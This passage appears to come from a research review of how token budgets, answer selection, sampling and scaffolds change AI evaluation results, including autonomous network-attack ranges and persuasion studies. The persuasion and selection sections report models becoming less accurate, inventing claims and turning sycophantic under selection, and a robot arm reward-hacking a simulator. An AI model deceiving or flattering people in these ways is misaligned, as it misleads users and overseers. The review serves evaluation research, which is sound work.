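Letting a model submit more than one answer helped on all five main benchmarks. Success rose from the first answer to the best result by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. HealthBench shows a large gain in this comparison because a few short answers fit easily within 16,000 tokens, so the smallest budget already included most of the benefit.

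Telling the model whether its answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further answers added 25 points with that feedback and 9 without. With feedback, the models also searched for longer, trying about a dozen answers before the gains stopped. The difference was small on SWE-Bench Pro (16 points against 13), and the researchers found no significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks. On TerminalBench, however, models reached most of their gain by the fifth answer with feedback and by the fourteenth without it.

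Someone with a difficult scientific question usually has no such feedback, so the relevant gain from a larger budget on Humanity's Last Exam is the 8 points the models achieved without feedback, rather than the 15 they achieved with it. Even that gain depends on someone being able to pick out the right answer among those submitted.

The cyber tasks have no such lower figure because AISI ran them only with feedback. The models learned whether they had completed the task, but not whether they had made partial progress. This seems close to the position of an attacker who wants a particular file and would recognize it on sight. If the attacker could not easily tell real data from a decoy, the result overstates the model's ability.

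### What newer models gain

AISI and Irregular had found that newer models gained more from large budgets. To examine how, McFadyen and colleagues separated three kinds of improvement. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, a threshold meant to exclude lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within reach. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve those tasks.

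Reach improved on every benchmark in the analysis. Between the oldest and the newest model, the chance that a hacking puzzle of average difficulty was within reach rose by about 49 percentage points. It rose by 25 points on TerminalBench and by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. On the puzzles, TerminalBench and FrontierMath, reach improved mainly on the harder tasks. Reliability rose on every benchmark except HealthBench, with a gain of 22 points on the puzzles.

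Efficiency was less consistent. The newest model used about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the puzzles within reach and about two thirds as many on TerminalBench, but the researchers found no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. This comparison could hide some progress, because newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. But on the 27 puzzles that every model could solve, the newest model used about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest, a smaller saving than on all the puzzles within reach.

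On the hacking puzzles, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to solve tasks at all. This trend was weak or absent on SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. An evaluator who keeps the same small budget for years will therefore miss more of what each new generation can do, at least on tasks like those in the first group. Average scores also hide some declines. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

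### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also used their existing runs to compare one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
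| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |

On the two question-and-answer benchmarks, ten fresh starts were much better, and the advantage appeared at a tiny budget. Starting again frees the model from its earlier mistakes and loses little, since there are no files or half-finished program to abandon. On the other three benchmarks, each run needs hundreds of thousands or millions of tokens to make progress, so splitting the budget helps only near the top of the tested range.

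A language model graded both question-and-answer benchmarks, and a lenient judge could make ten attempts look better than they were. McFadyen and colleagues checked this with two stronger judges. On Humanity's Last Exam, the original judge had wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers, far too few to explain a gain of 19 points. On HealthBench, about 17% of its scores were too high by more than 0.2 on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1, and about 18% were too low by as much. The researchers argue that these errors cancel out. They would in an average score, but here an answer counted as a success if it scored above 0.38, and one success in ten runs was enough. A score that is too high can then turn a failure into a success, while one that is too low does little harm if another run also succeeds. Some of the 28-point gain on HealthBench may therefore be noise.

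Newer models gained less from the split on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the six models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6) did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. That result could easily be chance, because there were only twelve problems and one group of ten runs for each, but the same tendency appears on TerminalBench, which has 86 tasks. Newer models may be better at recovering from their mistakes, which would explain this.

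The comparison holds the total token budget fixed, so it shows how to divide a given budget. Repetition can still help users who can increase their budget. Ten runs of 10 million tokens each have at least as good a chance of producing a success as a single run of that length.

### Human time, tokens and time horizons

The tokens an agent needs to solve a task tend to grow with the time a skilled person would need. AISI compared human times with the fewest tokens any agent used in a successful run on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cyber tasks of its own. The relation was a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. From a minute to an hour, this rule raises tokens about a thousandfold while human time rises sixtyfold, which is steeper than the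 fitted exponent allows if tokens rise as that power of human time. The rule is therefore best treated as very approximate, and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend.

A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The minimum of 30 million tokens for the 20-hour attack in The Last Ones is 1.5 million per hour of human work. If every task used tokens at that rate, a cap of 2.5 million would end all runs on tasks longer than 1 hour and 40 minutes, however capable the model. A cap of 50 million would allow tasks of up to 33 hours.

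AISI estimates that the best current models have an 80% time horizon on cyber tasks of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A low token cap also makes progress look slower, because two models that could manage tasks of 4 and 16 hours would get similar scores if both ran out of tokens before the two-hour mark. Among models released over the preceding year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every four months at the smaller budget, they would double about every two and a half months at the larger one.

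The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that its collection included only six tasks of eight hours or more, and that few people had been timed on them. The longest took 12 hours, so a horizon of 14 hours is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. The lower figure of 2 hours is also hard to reconcile with the May results, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks every time with only 2.5 million tokens. That figure may come from a trend fitted across several models and understate the best of them.

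AISI knows that the small budget understates what models can do, but keeps it because it makes results comparable over time and because models with larger budgets succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. In a July comparison of open and closed models, AISI still allowed 2.5 million tokens and five attempts per task. Those limits are reasonable for tracking a trend or ranking models, but the results would be misleading as evidence that a model cannot do something, because anyone can buy more than 2.5 million tokens.

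### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks, and it tests long sequences of actions that small puzzles leave out. In the range called The Last Ones, the agent must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database inside a company network. The steps include finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. McFadyen and colleagues reuse results that Folkerts and colleagues (2026) collected with budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

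Three of the five models were still making more progress with larger token budgets at the end of that range. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, appeared to be stuck at a low level, while Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the steps. A flat curve is therefore evidence of inability only when the score is low, and only for the scaffold tested.

AISI reported that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. At GPT-5.5's rate, eight independent attempts would give a 94% chance of at least one success. AISI also expected performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2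 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper models may be less capable.

The Last Ones is weakly defended, and its designers deliberately included a route for attackers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no such route. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly completed The Last Ones, failed every time.

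A budget can distort a comparison even between two models that both succeed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A cap of $200 per run would have preserved at least half of the newer model's successes and at most half of the older model's. An evaluator might then have reported a difference in ability, although the full runs show mainly a difference in efficiency.

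Twelve successes in twelve runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, by the same kind of bound that applies to runs of failures. The conditions also favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence of what the weights can do, but much weaker evidence that an attack on a defended company through the public product would succeed.

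### Rebuilding whole programs

The largest budgets come from software engineering. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, the model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can read the documentation, run the original on any input, compare the outputs and score its own version against a set of visible tests. To solve the task, its version must reproduce the original's output exactly on every test, including hidden ones, which make up about a third of the total.

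Many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task. On its leaderboard Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens and seven days for each attempt, and the accompanying paper set no time limit. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. In a shorter one, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. (The best versions of gotree failed one test out of 2,001, so by the strict rule they don't count as solutions.)

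Models still fail some tasks when given a large token budget. In *MirrorCode*'s first published results, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

Two features of the benchmark probably make it unusually favourable to long runs. The original program is an almost perfect verifier, which the agent can use at every step to find and fix its mistakes one by one. The programs are also open source, so models may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorised code and found that models rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did. It concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but does not explain most of them.

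### A single simple scaffold

*MirrorCode*, The Last Ones and the main experiment of McFadyen and colleagues all use versions of the ReAct scaffold, in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept theirs simple so that others could reproduce the work and the results would be a lower bound. They did not try scaffolds that explore several branches, use a verifier to guide the search or mix long runs with fresh starts. Any of these could shift the curves, perhaps by different amounts on different benchmarks.

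Giving the model feedback and crediting its best answer overstate how well it would perform for users without a verifier. In hacking and programming, the user can usually check the result, so it is more convincing to read the results as a lower bound. For expert questions and medical advice, the two biases act in opposite directions, and the published curves don't show which is larger.

AISI is now trying to define what it calls minimum informative budgets by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing as the budget rises. It is also working on ways to predict performance at high budgets from cheaper runs, since testing every new model at the largest budgets would be expensive. On the hacking puzzles, where AISI has tested the most models, none of the ten curves had leveled off at 50 million tokens.

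## Experiments that select outputs with verifiers and reward models

The experiments with larger token budgets mostly scored each run by its best answer. A person who wants to use that answer has to find it among the others, so the usefulness of the search depends on the method they have for finding it.

### Four search procedures

The simplest selection method is best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N finished outputs. It doesn't require access to the model's weights, so anyone who can pay for samples can use it, as long as they have a unit test, a reward model or another language model to score them.

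In score-weighted voting, the searcher groups outputs by final answer, adds up the scores in each group and returns the answer with the largest total. Suppose six runs give the answers 12, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 7, with scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. A plain majority vote returns 12, best-of-N returns 7 and the weighted vote returns 15. The method needs a scorer and answers short enough for a program to tell when two match, which rules out essays and most software. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the methods on reasoning tasks. With 16 samples per prompt, taking the output with the highest learned reward beat a random pick from the same samples in 26 of 27 settings, but weighted voting did best at the larger sample counts.

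In tree search, scoring starts before the answer is complete. The model writes several possible first steps, a reward model rates them, and the model then writes several continuations of the most promising ones. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) lists many variants, including Monte Carlo tree search, which can return to a branch it had set aside. The searcher must be able to restart the model from any chosen point and must have a reward model that can score unfinished work. Such scoring is difficult, since a good opening to a proof may look no different from a bad one, but it is very valuable because it lets the searcher find the steps one at a time.

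Evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidates, usually programs. The model receives some of the best and writes altered versions, a scoring program runs each new version, and the ones that score well join the pool. Small improvements can build up over many rounds. The method needs an automatic score that takes little enough compute to run thousands of times. The score must also measure partial progress, such as running time or the number of tests passed, because a check that reports only success or failure cannot rank candidates that all fail.

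### Early results and the division of a budget

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, applied repeated sampling to SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one sample and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Across several kinds of task, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, often rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples.

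The same year, Snell and colleagues studied how to allocate a fixed amount of computation. According to Iyengar, they divided it between searching for new answers and revising old ones, depending on how hard each question appeared to be. In 2025, Singhi and colleagues proposed a rule for dividing a computation budget between writing solutions and checking them. Under their rule, a budget ten times larger should go toward about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

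Iyengar tested several such rules on existing collections of samples, and each fell at least 2.5 percentage points short of the best possible allocation in some setting. "Use the strongest model" fell about 12 points short on MATH, because small budgets couldn't cover even one sample from that model. The adapted version of Singhi and colleagues' rule did as badly there, though Iyengar notes that they designed it for a narrower problem. Iyengar's own method, which first measures the models and the verifier on a small set of labelled tasks, came within 0.8 points of the best allocation in every setting. An evaluator who divides a search budget poorly can therefore underestimate the performance that someone who had run a pilot would get for the same money.

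### Gains without a perfect checker

The 56% on SWE-bench Lite is coverage, the share of issues for which at least one of the 250 patches passes the tests. The programmers who fixed each issue wrote those tests, so a developer with an open issue does not have them. A developer who already has a complete set of tests could get the full 40-point gain, but others need another way to choose among the patches.

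Iyengar's results on a similar benchmark give some idea of how much a fallible judge recovers. An agent built on a 32-billion-parameter model made 22 attempts at each of 492 issues from SWE-Bench Verified. A language model estimated the probability that each patch was correct, and the search accepted patches whose probability was above a threshold. Even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, this beat picking an attempt at random by only about 3.6 percentage points, averaged over searches of 1 to 16 attempts. With one attempt, requiring a probability of at least 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and there were no other attempts to replace them. Brown and colleagues used a different agent, different issues and a different number of attempts, so the two gains are not strictly comparable, but the gap between them is too large to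 ignore.

Unit tests also accept some wrong programs, and Stroebl and colleagues argued that resampling may therefore never let a weak model match a strong one. Iyengar repeated part of their analysis on the programming benchmark HumanEval, using a stricter set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

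Strong models write fewer wrong programs, so a higher false acceptance rate does not necessarily make resampling riskier with them. Suppose one model is right 10% of the time and has the lower false acceptance rate, while another is right 90% of the time and has the higher one. If the tests accept every correct program, about 88% of the first model's accepted programs are correct, compared with about 97% of the second's. The conclusion of Stroebl and colleagues therefore still holds. In practice, though, a verifier's error rate measured on an older model may be badly wrong for a newer one.

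Reward models have a similar weakness, but users can correct it by adjusting the score threshold, which a suite of unit tests doesn't have. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong mathematical answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version. The difference vanished when Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

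The best selector also varies by subject, so a small gain from one selector is weak evidence about what others would achieve. On MATH-500, which consists of competition problems, a score combining many reward models and judges picked correct answers 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for a panel of language-model judges. On GPQA, which consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the combined score reached about 43%, less than a single call to one judge (46–49%). Asking for nine verdicts instead of one added up to 4.8 points on GPQA and nothing on MATH-500, where at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers.

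### What sampling finds in base models

A base model has been through pre-training but not the later stages that turn it into a product. One of those stages is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR adds abilities or mainly makes the model's first sample as good as the best of many samples from the base model. If it mainly improves the first sample, someone with the base weights and a verifier can get much of the benefit without any further training.

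Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open base models with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For mathematics, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks. The trained versions did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of samples. This happened even when a trained model had led by nearly 30% with one sample. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 samples.

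With so many tries, a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful solutions to the hardest grade-school math problems that each model had solved. They found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They also saw the pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

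A smaller experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The paper isolates 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, always choosing its most likely next token, got wrong before the training but correct afterward. When the researchers sampled from the base model instead, it solved an average of 23.5% of these problems on the first try and all 29 within 64 tries. However, the paper also finds that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

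*Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* argues that pass@k at large k mixes ability with luck. Answers on the American contest AIME, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. The paper proposes counting a problem as solved only if a set share of the samples is correct. This is a sensible way to judge whether a model can reason, but it matters less to an attacker with a verifier, because an exploit found by luck works as well as any other.

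The crossover also depends on the task and the settings. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reproduces it on some tasks. But the trained models solved problems that their base models did not on a kind of logic puzzle that is probably rarer in pre-training data. The paper also finds that sampling with more randomness improves the trained models' results at large k. Yue and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.6 in their main comparison, which may have favoured the base models, although they tested other temperatures too.

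Later work has tried to identify when the base model overtakes the trained model. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and training uses 16 attempts, there is an 85% chance that all of them are wrong. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that on such problems training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it samples a correct one, so that it loses coverage the base model had. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) shows mathematically that the base model must overtake the trained model at large k if training has lowered the success rate on hard problems that the base model occasionally solved, but need not do so otherwise. This would reconcile Yue and colleagues' results with the finding that prolonged training keeps the trained model ahead.

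These models are mostly small and were trained briefly by the current standards of leading developers, so the size of the effect in current products is unknown. The results show that an evaluation of the finished product may miss tasks that its base model would solve in several hundred attempts. For models with downloadable weights, developers often publish both versions, and a user can run the search on whichever does better.

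### Power sampling, a search without a verifier

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, improve a base model's answers using only the model's own probabilities to score them. They aim to draw each complete answer with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the probability the model normally gives it. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

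Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it sharpens each token choice separately, without accounting for where the choice leads. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) illustrates the difference with a model that starts by guessing 60% of the time and by planning 40% of the time. If a plan always leads to one answer and guesses are spread evenly over three, then with an exponent of α = 2, low temperature favours guessing by 0.36 to 0.16. Power sampling favours the plan because it squares the probability of each complete answer before adding them up, which gives 0.4² = 0.16 for the plan and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for the guesses.

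There are too many possible answers to calculate these probabilities exactly, so Karan and Du approximate them. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. The program keeps or rejects the new version at random, with odds that depend on the probability the model assigns to each version. After ten such rewrites, it moves on to the next block. This method requires access to the model's token probabilities and the ability to restart the model at any point, which downloadable weights provide but many commercial services do not.

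The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one final answer. The last column shows the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
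| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Much of the gain from power sampling can be had by lowering the temperature, which requires no extra tokens. On MATH500, low temperature gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B 19.4 of the 25.2 points, and power sampling adds the other 5.8 for about 8.8 times as many tokens. Karan and Du also report that power sampling beats reinforcement learning by up to 59.8 points, but that figure is for the Phi model on HumanEval, where reinforcement learning had made the model worse. Power sampling's gain over low temperature there is 14.7 points, which is still a lot for a method that needs neither training nor a verifier.

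The table has no baseline that uses the same number of tokens to draw eight or nine ordinary samples and take a vote. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that power sampling can harm voting and other methods that select among samples afterwards. It makes correct answers more likely overall, but it concentrates the samples on a few dominant lines of reasoning, and voting needs varied samples. Their modified version, which limits this concentration, did better than standard multi-sample methods at the same budget.

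Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question the explanation. They fine-tuned a base model to match the target distribution much more closely than the samplers do, and the gains were noisy and appeared only for some models and tasks. They conclude that the method works because it selects answers to which the model already assigns high probability. One ordinary sample from these base models understated their ability by 10 to 50 points on the two benchmarks, which matters more to an evaluator than the explanation does.

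### Selecting for persuasion

All the scores so far are meant to identify correct answers. A search can also select for something else, which may change the model's other properties without changing its weights.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models meant to change their minds. The researchers trained a reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

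For two open Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, selecting outputs moved participants' opinions by a further 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. It raised the smaller model's effect on opinions from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Participants were assigned at random, so selection caused both changes.

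Hackenburg and colleagues describe selecting replies with a scorer as a form of post-training, although only the scorer was trained for persuasion and the weights of the model writing the replies did not change. They separately fine-tuned the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points and had no significant effect on persuasion. The loss of accuracy therefore came from selection, and calling both methods post-training would hide this.

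Falsehoods do not seem to have made the replies more persuasive. The selected replies contained about 1.15 more factual claims per conversation, and across the experiments the number of claims correlated with persuasion. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell but it did not become more persuasive. The reward model apparently favoured replies with many claims, and those replies were also less accurate.

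Selection helped the leading commercial models of the time much less. Choosing among 12 or 20 replies added 0.63 points of persuasion on average, perhaps because the replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Hackenburg and colleagues consider their results a lower bound, since the candidates at each turn all came from the same prompt. Changing the prompt could reduce accuracy more than selection did. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

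Training directly on persuasive success can change a model's replies more than best-of-12 selection, which can make any particular reply at most 12 times as likely at each turn. Training has no such limit. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen3 models as prosecutors in historical criminal cases, with another model as the juror. Against a stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. These numbers do not transfer directly to humans, because a model playing a juror may believe inventions that a person would question.

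### When selection makes a model less honest or less safe

The effect of selection on any trait depends on how common the trait is among the highest-scoring outputs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Let A be 1 for a sycophantic answer and 0 otherwise, and let U be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. Best-of-N changes the rate of sycophancy by

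N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

The covariance is positive when sycophantic answers tend to rank near the top. For instance, if 10% of all answers are sycophantic but half of the highest-scoring ones are, the rate rises from 10% towards 50% as N grows. If none of the highest-scoring answers are sycophantic, the rate falls towards zero.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score sycophantic answers above corrective ones. They used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and open reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When best-of-N was then run with a different model, sycophancy rose with N on those questions and fell on the rest. A developer who looked only at the average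 across all questions might therefore see an improvement even though selection made the model less honest on about a third of them. The 30–40% estimate is uncertain because the agreeing answers may also have had a more encouraging tone, and the reward models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

Physical safety has so far been tested in simulation. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied best-of-N to a frozen model that controls a robot arm. The model proposed up to 75 short movement sequences, a simulator predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the one with the best combined score for progress and safety. The researchers used an accurate simulator and three versions with deliberate errors, on 60 tasks with ten runs each.

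| Selection | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| None (one proposal) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, faulty simulators | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Selection with faulty simulators still helped overall. It achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. Measuring only completed tasks would make the faulty simulators look much better than they were.

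More search made results worse on some groups of tasks. On one group that tested safety around people, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% and violations rose from 10% to 18% as the number of proposals went from 30 to 75. Khattar and colleagues chose such examples because they show the problem clearly, and each rests on few runs. Their test of rejecting every proposal that the simulator predicted to be unsafe is more informative. The number of unsafe movements that still got through rose from 95 with five proposals to 161 with 75. A larger search turns up more proposals that are unsafe in ways the simulator misses, and a filter that relies on the simulator's predictions can't catch them.

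Less aggressive selection recovers some of the loss. When Khattar and colleagues chose randomly among the 75 proposals, giving higher-scoring ones better odds, safe completion rose by more than 4 points with two of the faulty simulators and by about 1 point with the third. The best selection strength differed among the three simulators. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents HedgeTune, a procedure for language models that searches for the right strength and clearly outperforms ordinary best-of-N with little overhead. Finding that strength presumably takes some reliable measurements of true quality, so such methods are easiest to use for people who can already check their scorer.

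## Experiments that change the scaffold

The experiments with large token budgets used only one simple scaffold, so they could not show how much the software around a model adds. To measure that, researchers hold the model and the tasks fixed and change the scaffold.

### From a simple loop to a coding product

In the ReAct loop of those experiments, each action takes a single model call. METR's more elaborate scaffold, Triframe, uses several calls per action. One call generates strategic advice, others generate candidate actions in parallel, and further calls compare the candidates. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action. This is effectively best-of-N applied to single steps, with the same model scoring the candidates.

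Another design divides a task among roles. A planner lists the steps, a worker carries them out with tools, and a rater accepts the result or sends it back. The planner usually works before any tool has returned a result, so its plan may rest on wrong guesses.

The commercial coding tools Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic, are built around a simple loop. Codex adds a better tool for editing files, and Claude Code lets the model start helper copies of itself to search through code or plan the next steps. According to METR, both tools give the model much longer instructions than METR's own scaffolds do, including an instruction to keep a to-do list, and each company has tuned its tool to its own models.

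Scaffolds also differ in when they stop and in how they handle old text when a run gets long. So swapping one for another usually changes several things at once, which makes the results hard to interpret.

### Measuring gains in training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to put such gains on a common scale. They collected published results on scaffolds, tools, prompts, answer selection and fine-tuning, and ran no new experiments. For each result, they estimated how much extra training compute would have improved the plain model by the same amount, which they called the compute-equivalent gain.

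To calculate the gain, one measures the score of a model trained with compute C, first without the added technique and then with it, and estimates the compute C′ that a plain model would need to match the second score. The gain is C′/C. Published results rarely allow an exact estimate of C′, so Davidson and colleagues mostly looked for a small model with the technique that beat a larger one without it. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain.

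One example from Davidson and colleagues is LATS, a scaffold that applies tree search to actions such as testing a piece of code. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took roughly ten times more compute to train, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. However, LATS used about 80 times more compute per problem. On a question-answering benchmark, LATS scored 39 points more than ReAct, while moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 added 15 points. If every tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, the gain is 10^(39/15), or about 400. Davidson and colleagues call this figure very uncertain because it extrapolates from two data points.

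Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5, and several had gains above 20. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the baselines were models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, often without any step-by-step reasoning. Asking a model to reason step by step was one of the techniques, with a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. Developers now train models to do this, so the gain is already part of the baseline. Even in 2023, the review found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting when it used data from newer models.

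The measure is also undefined for many agents. A bare language model cannot run code or browse the web, so no amount of training would let it match an agent on tasks that require those actions, and C′ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing agent scaffolds with one another instead, as later experiments do.

### Large gaps on GAIA and SWE-Bench Verified

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first was ReAct, the second had a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had a planner that wrote a plan without tools and an executor that followed it. The questions included 53 from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, and each of five models attempted every question three times per scaffold. Starace registered the design and hypotheses in advance.

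The table gives the share of correct answers on the harder questions, calculated from Starace's counts. It leaves out runs that ended in one particular software error.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner and executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
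| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

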